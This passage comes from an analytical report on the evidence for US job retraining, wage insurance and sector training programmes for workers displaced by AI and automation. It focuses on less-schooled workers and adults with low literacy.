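Hyman and colleagues describe a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work. Trainees who did so gained $1,039, compared with an average of $1,466 for trainees from exposed occupations, though many people belong to both groups. Their gain was 54% smaller than that of trainees who aimed for less exposed occupations. Trainees chose their own targets, so the target may not have caused the difference.

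Former customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers. Truck driving is among the occupations most exposed to robots, so someone who retrains as a driver to avoid competition from chatbots may later face it from driverless trucks. Nursing assistants tended to gain by qualifying as registered nurses, which raised their pay without changing their exposure to AI much.

Hyman and colleagues report more favourable results in a revised version of the paper, which uses data up to 2024. They now find that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more training in skills that complement AI. In the August version, they suggested another explanation, which could also be right. They argued that training is worth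 more when employers are short of staff, because a certificate helps employers choose among applicants they would normally pass over.

The August version also estimates that 25 to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that trainees who leave them tend to end up with both higher pay and more AI-exposed work than their matched counterparts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about a quarter of trainees would exceed their counterparts on both by chance if training had no effect and pay and exposure were unrelated. Among occupations that were already highly exposed, the share was only 21 to 23%.

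### What the pay estimates leave out

The main estimates cover only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three quarters after it. They therefore leave out anyone who finished a course and found no work. When Hyman and colleagues added people with no earnings, the results hardly changed, so this gap seems less serious than some of the others.

Occupation codes were complete for only 22% of training records. Trainees with and without codes had similar schooling and earlier pay, but Jacobs and Canedy point out that the offices with the best records may also run the best programmes.

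A bigger concern is how people came to be trained. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions make selection partly random, but caseworkers may approve the applicants who seem most likely to finish. Trainees and their counterparts had earned nearly the same before the programme, which is reassuring, but they may still have differed in motivation. Also, 30% of trainees from exposed occupations had a job when they enrolled, compared with 20% of their counterparts, and this difference could matter a good deal.

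The estimates also ignore pay that people lose while they train, because they start only after a person leaves the programme. Trainees from exposed occupations stayed for 1.9 quarters longer than their counterparts. If a trainee could have spent that time working at her old pay, she gave up:

1.9 × $10,949 ≈ $20,800

At $1,466 a quarter, she would need about three and a half years to earn that back, but the study follows her for nine months. At $3,000 a quarter, she would need less than two years. The cost is much smaller for people who work while training or who would have been unemployed anyway.

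Hyman and colleagues do not report gains by schooling. Less-schooled workers were 45% of the trainees from exposed occupations and 57% of the other trainees, so the average gains are only a rough guide to theirs. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warned in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding that everyone should retrain. She also noted that people in the data could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing.

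### Do participants leave routine work?

Jacobs and Canedy asked whether people who used WIOA moved into jobs that were harder to automate as well as better paid. They measured this with the routine task intensity of each person's job before and after the programme, split into cognitive tasks, such as processing records, and manual ones, such as assembly. Their score for each person is:

index = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

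W is the change in pay, and C and M are the changes in routine cognitive and routine manual tasks. Each runs from −1 to 1, and an index above zero counts as an improvement.

Suppose a cashier becomes a truck driver and her pay doubles from $5,000 to $10,000 a quarter. The index puts pay on a scale much like a logarithm. If that scale runs from zero to $30,000, doubling her pay makes W only about 0.06. Suppose also that her new job has fewer routine cognitive tasks (C = −0.10) and more routine manual ones (M = 0.20). Her index is:

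0.5 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.005

She has twice the income but scores almost zero on the index, while a person who goes from no earnings to $5,000 a quarter in an equally routine job scores about 0.42. The index therefore depends far more on whether people earn anything at all than on whether they find better-paid work.

Among participants with usable data, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA rarely moves people into work less exposed to automation. Ni suggests that some trainees want a credential for a job like their last one, so returning to the same occupation is not always a failure.

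The next table gives results by schooling. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the main index for only about 1% of records, because the rest lacked occupation codes or pay data. They also calculated a cruder version for almost half of the records, using the average tasks in each person's industry.

| Highest schooling | Average index | Share who improved | Share who improved, industry version |
|---|---|---|---|
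| No high-school diploma | 0.06 | 60% | 49% |
| High-school diploma | 0.05 | 60% | 49% |
| At least a year of college, no degree | 0.04 | 57% | 48% |
| Associate degree | 0.03 | 55% | 47% |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.02 | 51% | 45% |
| Advanced degree | 0.02 | 49% | 43% |

Less-schooled participants did slightly better than graduates on both versions, but on the broader version they were about as likely to end up worse off as better off. Most people in the table received no training, so these results can't be attributed to retraining.

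The pattern by schooling may not reflect WIOA's help at all. People often seek help when their earnings are unusually low. A warehouse worker who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might lose half his shifts, visit a job centre, and then get his usual hours back. His recorded pay would double even if the centre had done nothing for him. Low earners can also raise their pay more easily than a laid-off manager who has to match a high salary.

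Trainees were only slightly more likely to improve than other participants, at 61% compared with 58%. Their pay rose more, but so did the routine content of their work, by 0.02 for cognitive tasks and 0.06 for manual ones. Positive values mean more routine work under Jacobs and Canedy's formula, and the trainees' reported average index of 0.06 fits only that reading, although they describe these changes as small improvements. An increase in routine work is plausible because 16% of trainees worked as heavy-truck drivers after training, the most common occupation. The next most common was registered nursing, at 5%.

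Jacobs and Canedy found that trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index than similar people who had no training. This difference is tiny and depends on how much weight the index gives to pay. In a test with 500 random sets of weights, the ranking of trained and untrained participants reversed in about seven out of ten cases. The index is better evidence that few people leave routine work than it is of whether training helps.

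### The randomised trial of federal training

Random assignment removes the doubt about motivation, and the government ran one large randomised trial under WIA. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes the results. Mathematica and its partners enrolled more than 35,000 customers at job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group could use only the basic services open to everyone, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get that help and federally funded training.

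One-to-one help had raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17%, after 15 months (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016). Over the full follow-up period, it raised earnings by between $3,300 and $7,100 per customer, depending on the data source, according to the page for a companion report by D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015).

The results for training were inconclusive. The U.S. Department of Labor, which paid for the trial, says the evidence suggests no gain from WIA-funded training within 30 months. The trial could not settle the matter because many people without access to federally funded training found a course elsewhere. Suppose 45% of the group with access enrolled in a course and 35% of the group without it did too. Even if training raised each trainee's pay by $1,470 a quarter, average pay in the two groups would differ by only:

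(0.45 − 0.35) × $1,470 = $147

Ordinary variation in earnings could easily hide a difference that small. The department says the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding, but thinks they are probably relevant to WIOA too.

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies start measuring earnings at different times. The trial counted earnings from the day people enrolled, including the months they spent in class. Hyman and colleagues start after the programme ends. A course could therefore show no earnings gain over 30 months and still raise pay in the quarters just after it.

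Jacobs and Canedy's slightly negative result is also compatible with a pay gain, because trainees could earn noticeably more and still score lower on the index. On the pay scale in the cashier example, a 13% pay rise adds only about 0.006 to the index, while trainees' extra routine work, compared with other participants, subtracts about 0.015. The sum is −0.009, the same as the matched estimate, though the exact agreement is partly luck because the routine-work figures do not adjust for differences between the groups.

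The two studies of WIOA records also seem to disagree about recent years. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants who improved fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains from training in 2022–2024. Most of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data had no training. If untrained participants were doing worse, trainees' advantage over them could grow even if trainees weren't doing especially well.

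The state of the economy probably affects the results of retraining, though researchers disagree about how. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when workers were scarce, whereas the trial took place in a weak economy. But a review they cite, covering more than 200 evaluations, suggests that such programmes do better when unemployment is high.

The results of training also depend on who is trained. Andersson and colleagues followed people who registered for WIA in two states between 1999 and 2005. Over the next three years, training raised employment and earnings for people in the adult programme, who were more often poor. Dislocated workers who trained did worse than they would have without training in one state, while in the other they did worse at first and slightly better later. Laid-off workers may give up more pay during a course, and a short course may not replace the experience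 they built up in their old jobs.

The evidence for one-to-one help is stronger than the evidence for training because it comes from random assignment. Training probably raises pay for some people who complete it and find work, but $3,000 a quarter is likely too high an estimate of its average benefit, given who gets approved and how much pay trainees lose while training.

### When many people need training at once

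All these studies describe a system that trains few people. Manning and Aguirre count 6.1 million Americans in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers would struggle to adapt. Only some of them will lose their jobs, but training them all with 200,000 vouchers a year would take about 30 years, even if nobody else got a voucher. Money is less of an obstacle. At $2,500 each, the vouchers would cost about $15 billion in total, less than the government spends on Pell Grants in a year. Colleges would still have to find teachers and classrooms, and employers would have to hire the graduates.

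Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models what happens when displaced workers have to queue for help. The number who complete their retraining each year is:

completions = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number waiting or in training, and ρ is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 200,000 and ρ is 1 a year. With 100,000 people in the system, about 79,000 finish each year, or 79 in every 100. With a million, the system is close to its limit and almost 199,000 finish, but that is only 20 in every 100, so each person waits far longer.

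Some people stop waiting and leave the labour force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits. Levy Yeyati compares two scenarios in which AI eventually automates the same amount of work. In the slower one, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster one, it takes 4.4 years, and 26% leave. Workers who do retrain also enter their new occupations within a short period, which temporarily lowers pay there.

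Each person who joins the queue slows it for everyone else. At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. A company that saves money by automating early does not pay that cost, so it may automate sooner than is best for the economy.

These are results from a model, not measurements, and the 8% is an assumption based on data about displaced workers. The model's main scenario also assumes a generous retraining capacity of 2.6% of the workforce a year. That is nearly four million Americans, almost 20 times the number of WIOA vouchers. Employers and colleges also retrain people without vouchers, so the real gap is smaller. The model does not separate workers by schooling or literacy, but someone who needs a reading course before an occupational one would take up more capacity than a former office worker would.

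More training places would not create more vacancies. If a town has ten openings for truck drivers and a college trains 50 people for them, at least 40 will have to look elsewhere. Comparing trainees with similar untrained people can fail to reveal this problem when few people are trained. If a trainee gets a job that an untrained person would otherwise have filled, that job appears in the comparison as a gain from training, although the number of people in work has not changed.

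## Routes for people who will not move into office work

In sector training programmes, staff ask employers in one industry which jobs they struggle to fill, then train people for those jobs. These programmes have produced some of the largest pay gains in American trials of training. But most test applicants' reading first, and the largest gains came from courses leading to computer and finance jobs. There is less evidence for the other routes open to people who read poorly or want practical work.

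### What sector programmes achieve

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials that covered eight programmes and 6,465 people. Each trial offered places at random to some of the applicants who had passed the entry checks. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree, but almost all had a high-school diploma or its equivalent. The programmes taught trainees a trade, prepared them for interviews, found them jobs and often stayed in touch with them and their employers afterwards.

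Earnings rose by 14 to 38% in the year after training. In the three trials with longer follow-ups, they were still 12 to 34% higher in the latest year available. The table gives each programme's results and its entry rules during the trials, from J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022), a summary of the same research. "Weak" marks results significant only at the 10% level, and "n.s." marks those that are not statistically significant.

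| Programme | Jobs it trained people for | Reading and maths test (US school grade) | Other entry rules | Earnings effect, year 2 | Latest effect in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | IT, finance | Own assessment | Aged 18 to 24, diploma, drug and background checks | +37.7% | +33.5% (year 5) |
| Per Scholas | IT | 10th | Diploma | +25.9% | +19.6% (year 6) |
| JVS-Boston | Clerical, medical office | 6th to 8th | Diploma | +35.0% | |
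| Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership | Manufacturing, construction, health care | 6th to 10th | Driving licence, drug test | +27.4% | |
| Towards Employment | Health care, manufacturing | 6th to 10th | Drug and background checks | +14.0% (weak) | +7.7% (n.s., year 6) |
| Madison Strategies | Transport, manufacturing | 8th | Driving licence, dexterity and mechanical tests | +12.4% (weak) | +3.8% (n.s., year 6) |
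| St. Nick's Alliance | Pest control, environmental clean-up | 9th | Driving licence, drug test | +1.3% (n.s.) | +12.3% (n.s., year 6) |
| Project QUEST | Health care | None listed | Diploma, 20 working years ahead | −17.7% | +14.9% (weak, year 11) |

Project QUEST's loss in year 2 arose because most of its trainees were still at college full-time.

The programmes with the strongest lasting results, Year Up and Per Scholas, lead to knowledge work. Social Programs That Work (2026), a website that rates trials of social policies, reports that Year Up raised earnings by 30%, or $8,251, in the seventh year. The site's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports an average gain of about 15% over ten years. The people in that trial enrolled between 2011 and 2013, and many became computer support specialists, so their gains are a poor guide to the value of such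 a course now that AI can answer many support questions. JVS-Boston prepared people for medical office work, which is now among the jobs most exposed to AI.

The evidence on manual work is more mixed. The Wisconsin programme, which employers and unions run together, raised earnings by 27%, and Katz and colleagues cite a later manufacturing programme in Illinois that raised them by 28%. Neither figure goes beyond the second year. The other practical courses in the table were part of WorkAdvance, a trial of four programmes, including Per Scholas. The research organisation MDRC evaluated the trial. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, only Per Scholas had a detectable effect on earnings seven years after enrolment.

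The other three may still have helped a little. St. Nick's Alliance had only 479 people in the trial, and its estimated effect for the second and third years has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a gain of 10%.

A better explanation for the differences is how well the target jobs paid. WorkAdvance raised the share of people working in the industry they had applied to train for from 21% to 45%. Among people who answered the follow-up survey, it raised average earnings in the second year by $2,411. If the whole gain came from those additional people in the target industry, each of them earned about $10,000 more:

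$2,411 / 0.24 ≈ $10,000

At St. Nick's Alliance, trainees also moved into the target industry more often, but average earnings there were $30,062, little more than the $27,747 in the industries where the other trainees worked. A programme can therefore place people in its target industry while raising their pay only slightly.

Training seems to matter as well as placement. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment at first tried to put about half their participants straight into jobs and train them later. Staff thought this worked badly, and both programmes had better results once they trained nearly everyone first. The improvement could be due to chance or to the experience the programmes had gained by then.

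Sector programmes cost far more than a typical WIOA voucher, which is worth $2,500. Per Scholas costs about $8,000 a person and Project QUEST about $14,400. Per Scholas produced cumulative earnings gains of $28,661 over five years, well above its cost, but St. Nick's Alliance did not recover its costs in that time.

As with WIOA training, participants could gain partly by taking jobs that other applicants would have got. Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment in which helping some young people look for work reduced other people's chances of finding it where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes target industries that are short of staff, which should limit the problem.

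### Entry tests and low literacy

American sixth-graders are 11 or 12 years old and tenth-graders 15 or 16. School grades don't match the OECD's literacy levels exactly, but a tenth-grade test would probably exclude nearly everyone with low literacy. Someone near the top of Level 1 might pass a sixth-grade test, which was enough to get into some courses in Wisconsin, Boston and Ohio.

The maths half of the test is a further obstacle. The OECD's figures imply that about three-quarters of adults with low literacy also have trouble with numbers.

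Because random assignment came after the tests, the trials provide no evidence on people who failed them. The tests may exclude people who could have benefited. They may also help the programmes work by keeping courses at a manageable level and reassuring employers about the people they hire. Per Scholas also turns away applicants who could easily find a good job without it.

Programmes are reluctant to drop the tests because a course takes longer to pay for itself when fewer trainees earn the certificate. Suppose a course costs $8,000 a person and the certificate raises pay by $5,000 a year. If 70 out of 100 trainees earn it, the average gain is $3,500 a year and the course pays for itself in a little over two years. If only 20 do, the average gain is $1,000 a year and it takes eight years.

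Katz and colleagues treat looser screening as an open question. They mention a proposal to let people who cannot yet pass the tests start in a youth programme or a subsidised job and move to a sector programme later. The first stage alone may raise pay only a little, since a trial of YouthBuild, one of the programmes in the proposal, found earnings gains of under 10% after three to four years.

### Apprenticeships and paid training at work

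Apprentices earn a wage while they train, which college trainees often have to give up. Jacobs and Canedy found that employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, had the highest success rate among people in WIOA programmes. Yet apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and paid training at work made up less than 10%.

This finding does not come from a trial, and it probably overstates the benefits of apprenticeships, because employers choose their apprentices and Jacobs and Canedy's index favours any programme that comes with a job. Success also became less common with age. The researchers suspect the decline is steeper than their data show, because the data leave out people who found no work.

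Employers have a reason to offer less of this training than would be useful. Suppose a garage spends $5,000 training a mechanic, who then brings in an extra $3,000 a year. The garage raises her pay by $1,000 a year and keeps the other $2,000. If she stays for three years, it comes out $1,000 ahead. If a rival hires her after one year, it loses $3,000, although her skills are as valuable as before. Public money or an agreement among employers can make up for this loss.

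Training inside a single firm may also be worth less to the worker than training that other employers recognise. Katz and colleagues cite a trial with disadvantaged young people in Uganda, where pay gains lasted longer after vocational courses that ended in a recognised certificate than after firm training of the same length. An apprenticeship that leads to a recognised qualification could provide both a wage and a skill that other employers value.

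Apprenticeships should suit people who read poorly because they involve learning by doing. But many also include classroom lessons and written exams, and employers can set whatever entry tests they like.

### Reading courses, alone and with job training

Poor reading keeps people out of many of these programmes, but few of the people who might need a reading course are looking for one. The OECD asked adults whether, in the past year, they had wanted to take part in any learning but been unable to. Only 18% of those with weak literacy or numeracy said yes, compared with 27% of other adults. In the weaker group, 27% took part in some learning, so at least 55% neither took part nor said they had wanted to but couldn't. Among other adults, that share could be as low as 23%.

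These answers cover all kinds of adult learning, and some people may have shown no interest because nothing suitable was on offer. Among adults with weak skills who had wanted to learn but couldn't, about a quarter said they lacked time because of work, a fifth cited family duties and 13% cited cost. Making courses free would therefore help fewer people than holding them during paid working hours.

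Many of these adults may also see little to gain from a course. When the OECD grouped adults over 24 with weak skills, about a third were in relatively good jobs, and four-fifths of that third were highly satisfied with their lives. In a separate grouping by background, the largest group (43%) were mostly native-born people whose parents had little schooling. Their average age was 54, which leaves few working years to benefit from a course.

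Better reading does not necessarily lead to better pay. Suppose a woman who scores 190 on the OECD's literacy scale takes a reading course and reaches 215. She will find messages and forms easier to read, but she is still at Level 1 and would still fail a test that requires Level 2. A man whose reading course takes him from 220 to 230 has improved much less, but he has reached Level 2 and may now pass the test and get a place on a welding course. Her reading course would therefore look better than his in an evaluation that measures only reading scores, but worse in one that measures only earnings.

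Credentials may not raise pay either, at least at first. A college programme in Arizona that prepared people for health care jobs helped many more of them earn credentials, but Katz and colleagues report no detectable effect on earnings by the third year.

Some sector programmes combine basic education with job training. JVS-Boston offered English lessons and tutoring in basic skills, and the Wisconsin partnership gave remedial lessons to those who needed them. Project QUEST let students with weak reading or maths take longer to finish their college courses, which lasted one to three years.

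Project QUEST also has the longest follow-up of any programme in the table. Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* (2024) reports earnings gains of 15 to 20%, or about $6,000 a year, in years 9 to 14. The results for the last two of those years were not statistically significant, and the trial had only 410 people at a single site. It tested lessons, counselling and financial help together, so it cannot show what the remedial teaching contributed. All participants had a high-school diploma and had to enrol at a college, so the trial is weak evidence for people who read at Level 1.

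### Care, construction and repair

Care work is the alternative most often suggested for less-schooled people if clerical jobs disappear. According to Jacobs and Canedy, the economist David Deming suggests that about 40% of people in WIOA programmes end up in low-paid support jobs that are in high demand, such as nursing assistant. He thinks these jobs offer poor prospects and are highly vulnerable to automation. Their vulnerability is debatable, since health care support has only average exposure to robots and below-average exposure to generative AI.

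Low pay is the more certain problem. Towards Employment's trainees who found work in its target industries most often became personal care aides or nursing assistants. Katz and colleagues found that personal care aides earned an average of $13,026 a year and nursing assistants $18,803. Short hours probably explain part of these low earnings. In the same data, truck drivers earned $30,464 and workers who remove hazardous materials $32,838.

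Katz and colleagues also describe three more recent trials of health care training, in which courses lasted six to eight months. None found a detectable gain in earnings within three years. Participants received little more training than the comparison groups, who could find courses elsewhere, and the programmes seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. Six years after Project QUEST's trial began, 29.4% of those offered a place worked as nurses, technicians or in similar health care jobs, compared with 21.5% of those not offered one.

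Evidence from Ohio also favours longer study. Leung and Pei (2023) matched unemployed people who enrolled at colleges and other post-secondary institutions with similar people who did not. Those who enrolled earned less for two years, but 6% more three to four years after enrolling. The gain came from people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care.

The care jobs that a Level 1 reader can enter pay poorly, and those that raise pay mostly require college courses and a lot of reading. Even aides have to read some things, such as medicine labels and care plans, and misreading them can hurt someone.

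Construction and repair generally pay better than care work at entry level, and some training courses are short. Madison Strategies sent people on courses of 4 to 32 weeks in subjects such as welding and diesel repair. It required a driving licence and tested applicants' reading, manual dexterity and mechanical aptitude, so willingness to do physical work was not enough to get in.

Construction work is hard on the body, as is care work that involves lifting patients. Moving to a building site will not help someone who is leaving a warehouse because of a bad back. Construction jobs are also sensitive to interest rates and highly exposed to robots.

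### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps people who take a worse-paid job after losing a better one. It requires no course and no reading test. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, which ran until 2022. Workers could claim if they were at least 50 and their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The payment was:

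yearly payment = up to ½ × (old pay − new pay)

Payments could last two years and total no more than $10,000. Someone whose annual pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 could get $5,000 a year. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect. People who lose a job at 49 are much like those who lose one at 50, so a sharp difference between the two groups probably comes from the rules. But the rules for disability benefits also change at 50, and those benefits may lead some people to stop working. The researchers therefore also measured the difference among workers whose trade assistance claims the government had refused.

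To see how this works, suppose employment among covered workers is 6 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it, while among refused workers it is 4 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is:

6 − (−4) = 10 percentage points

The actual estimates were 8 to 17 points over the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the payments. This was a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 that ineligible workers just below the age limit earned on average in the same period.

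Hyman and colleagues attribute the $18,000 gain mainly to people returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work, so the gain works out to about $14,300 per extra quarter worked. Even someone earning $50,000 a year, the highest salary that qualified for payments, makes only $12,500 a quarter. Returning sooner could therefore explain most of the gain but probably not all of it, and the $18,000 estimate may be somewhat too high.

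Workers under 50, the comparison group, had to train to keep their extended unemployment benefits, which may have kept some of them out of work for longer. However, the researchers' model suggests that the results do not depend on how generous those benefits were. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same scheme in Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, older workers who choose wage insurance over training may lose little.

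Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, and their new jobs were no better or worse on the available measures. The effect showed no sign of varying with schooling, so this is one of the few policies with evidence that it works as well for less-schooled workers as for others. The study did not measure literacy.

The wage insurance scheme appears to have paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but a much larger one might not. If wage insurance covered everyone who lost an office job to AI, more of them could afford to take jobs in shops or care homes, where they would compete with people who already depend on those jobs and receive no wage top-up.

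### A 50-year-old cashier who reads at Level 1

Suppose a cashier finished high school, reads at Level 1 and earned $30,000 a year until her store replaced most of its tills. She is 50 and wants to keep working until 65.

Under the entry rules in the trials, she is too old for Year Up and would almost certainly fail the Per Scholas test. Project QUEST would have wanted her to work for another 20 years, until she was 70. Her best chance of a place on a sector programme is a course like those in Wisconsin, if she has a driving licence and can pass a sixth-grade test in reading and maths. The 27% average gain there may not hold for someone who only just passes.

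If she fails the test, she could take a free evening reading course and try again in a year. She loses little by this if she is working in the meantime, but she may still not pass even if her reading improves. She could also apply for an apprenticeship, though places are few and an employer may prefer someone who will stay for 30 years.

She could start sooner as a home care aide or by collecting online orders in a supermarket, where a screen shows her one item at a time. If her new job paid $24,000 a year, wage insurance under the old trade scheme's formula would give her $3,000 a year for two years, half of her lost pay. She meets the age requirement, but she would not have qualified even before the scheme ended, because she lost her job to a machine rather than to foreign trade.

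Her remaining option is the job centre, where staff can read advertisements with her and help her fill in applications. In the large federal trial, this kind of one-to-one help raised earnings by an average of about $600 a quarter. If her earnings rose by that much, she would make $26,400 a year instead of $24,000, still $3,600 less than she made as a cashier.
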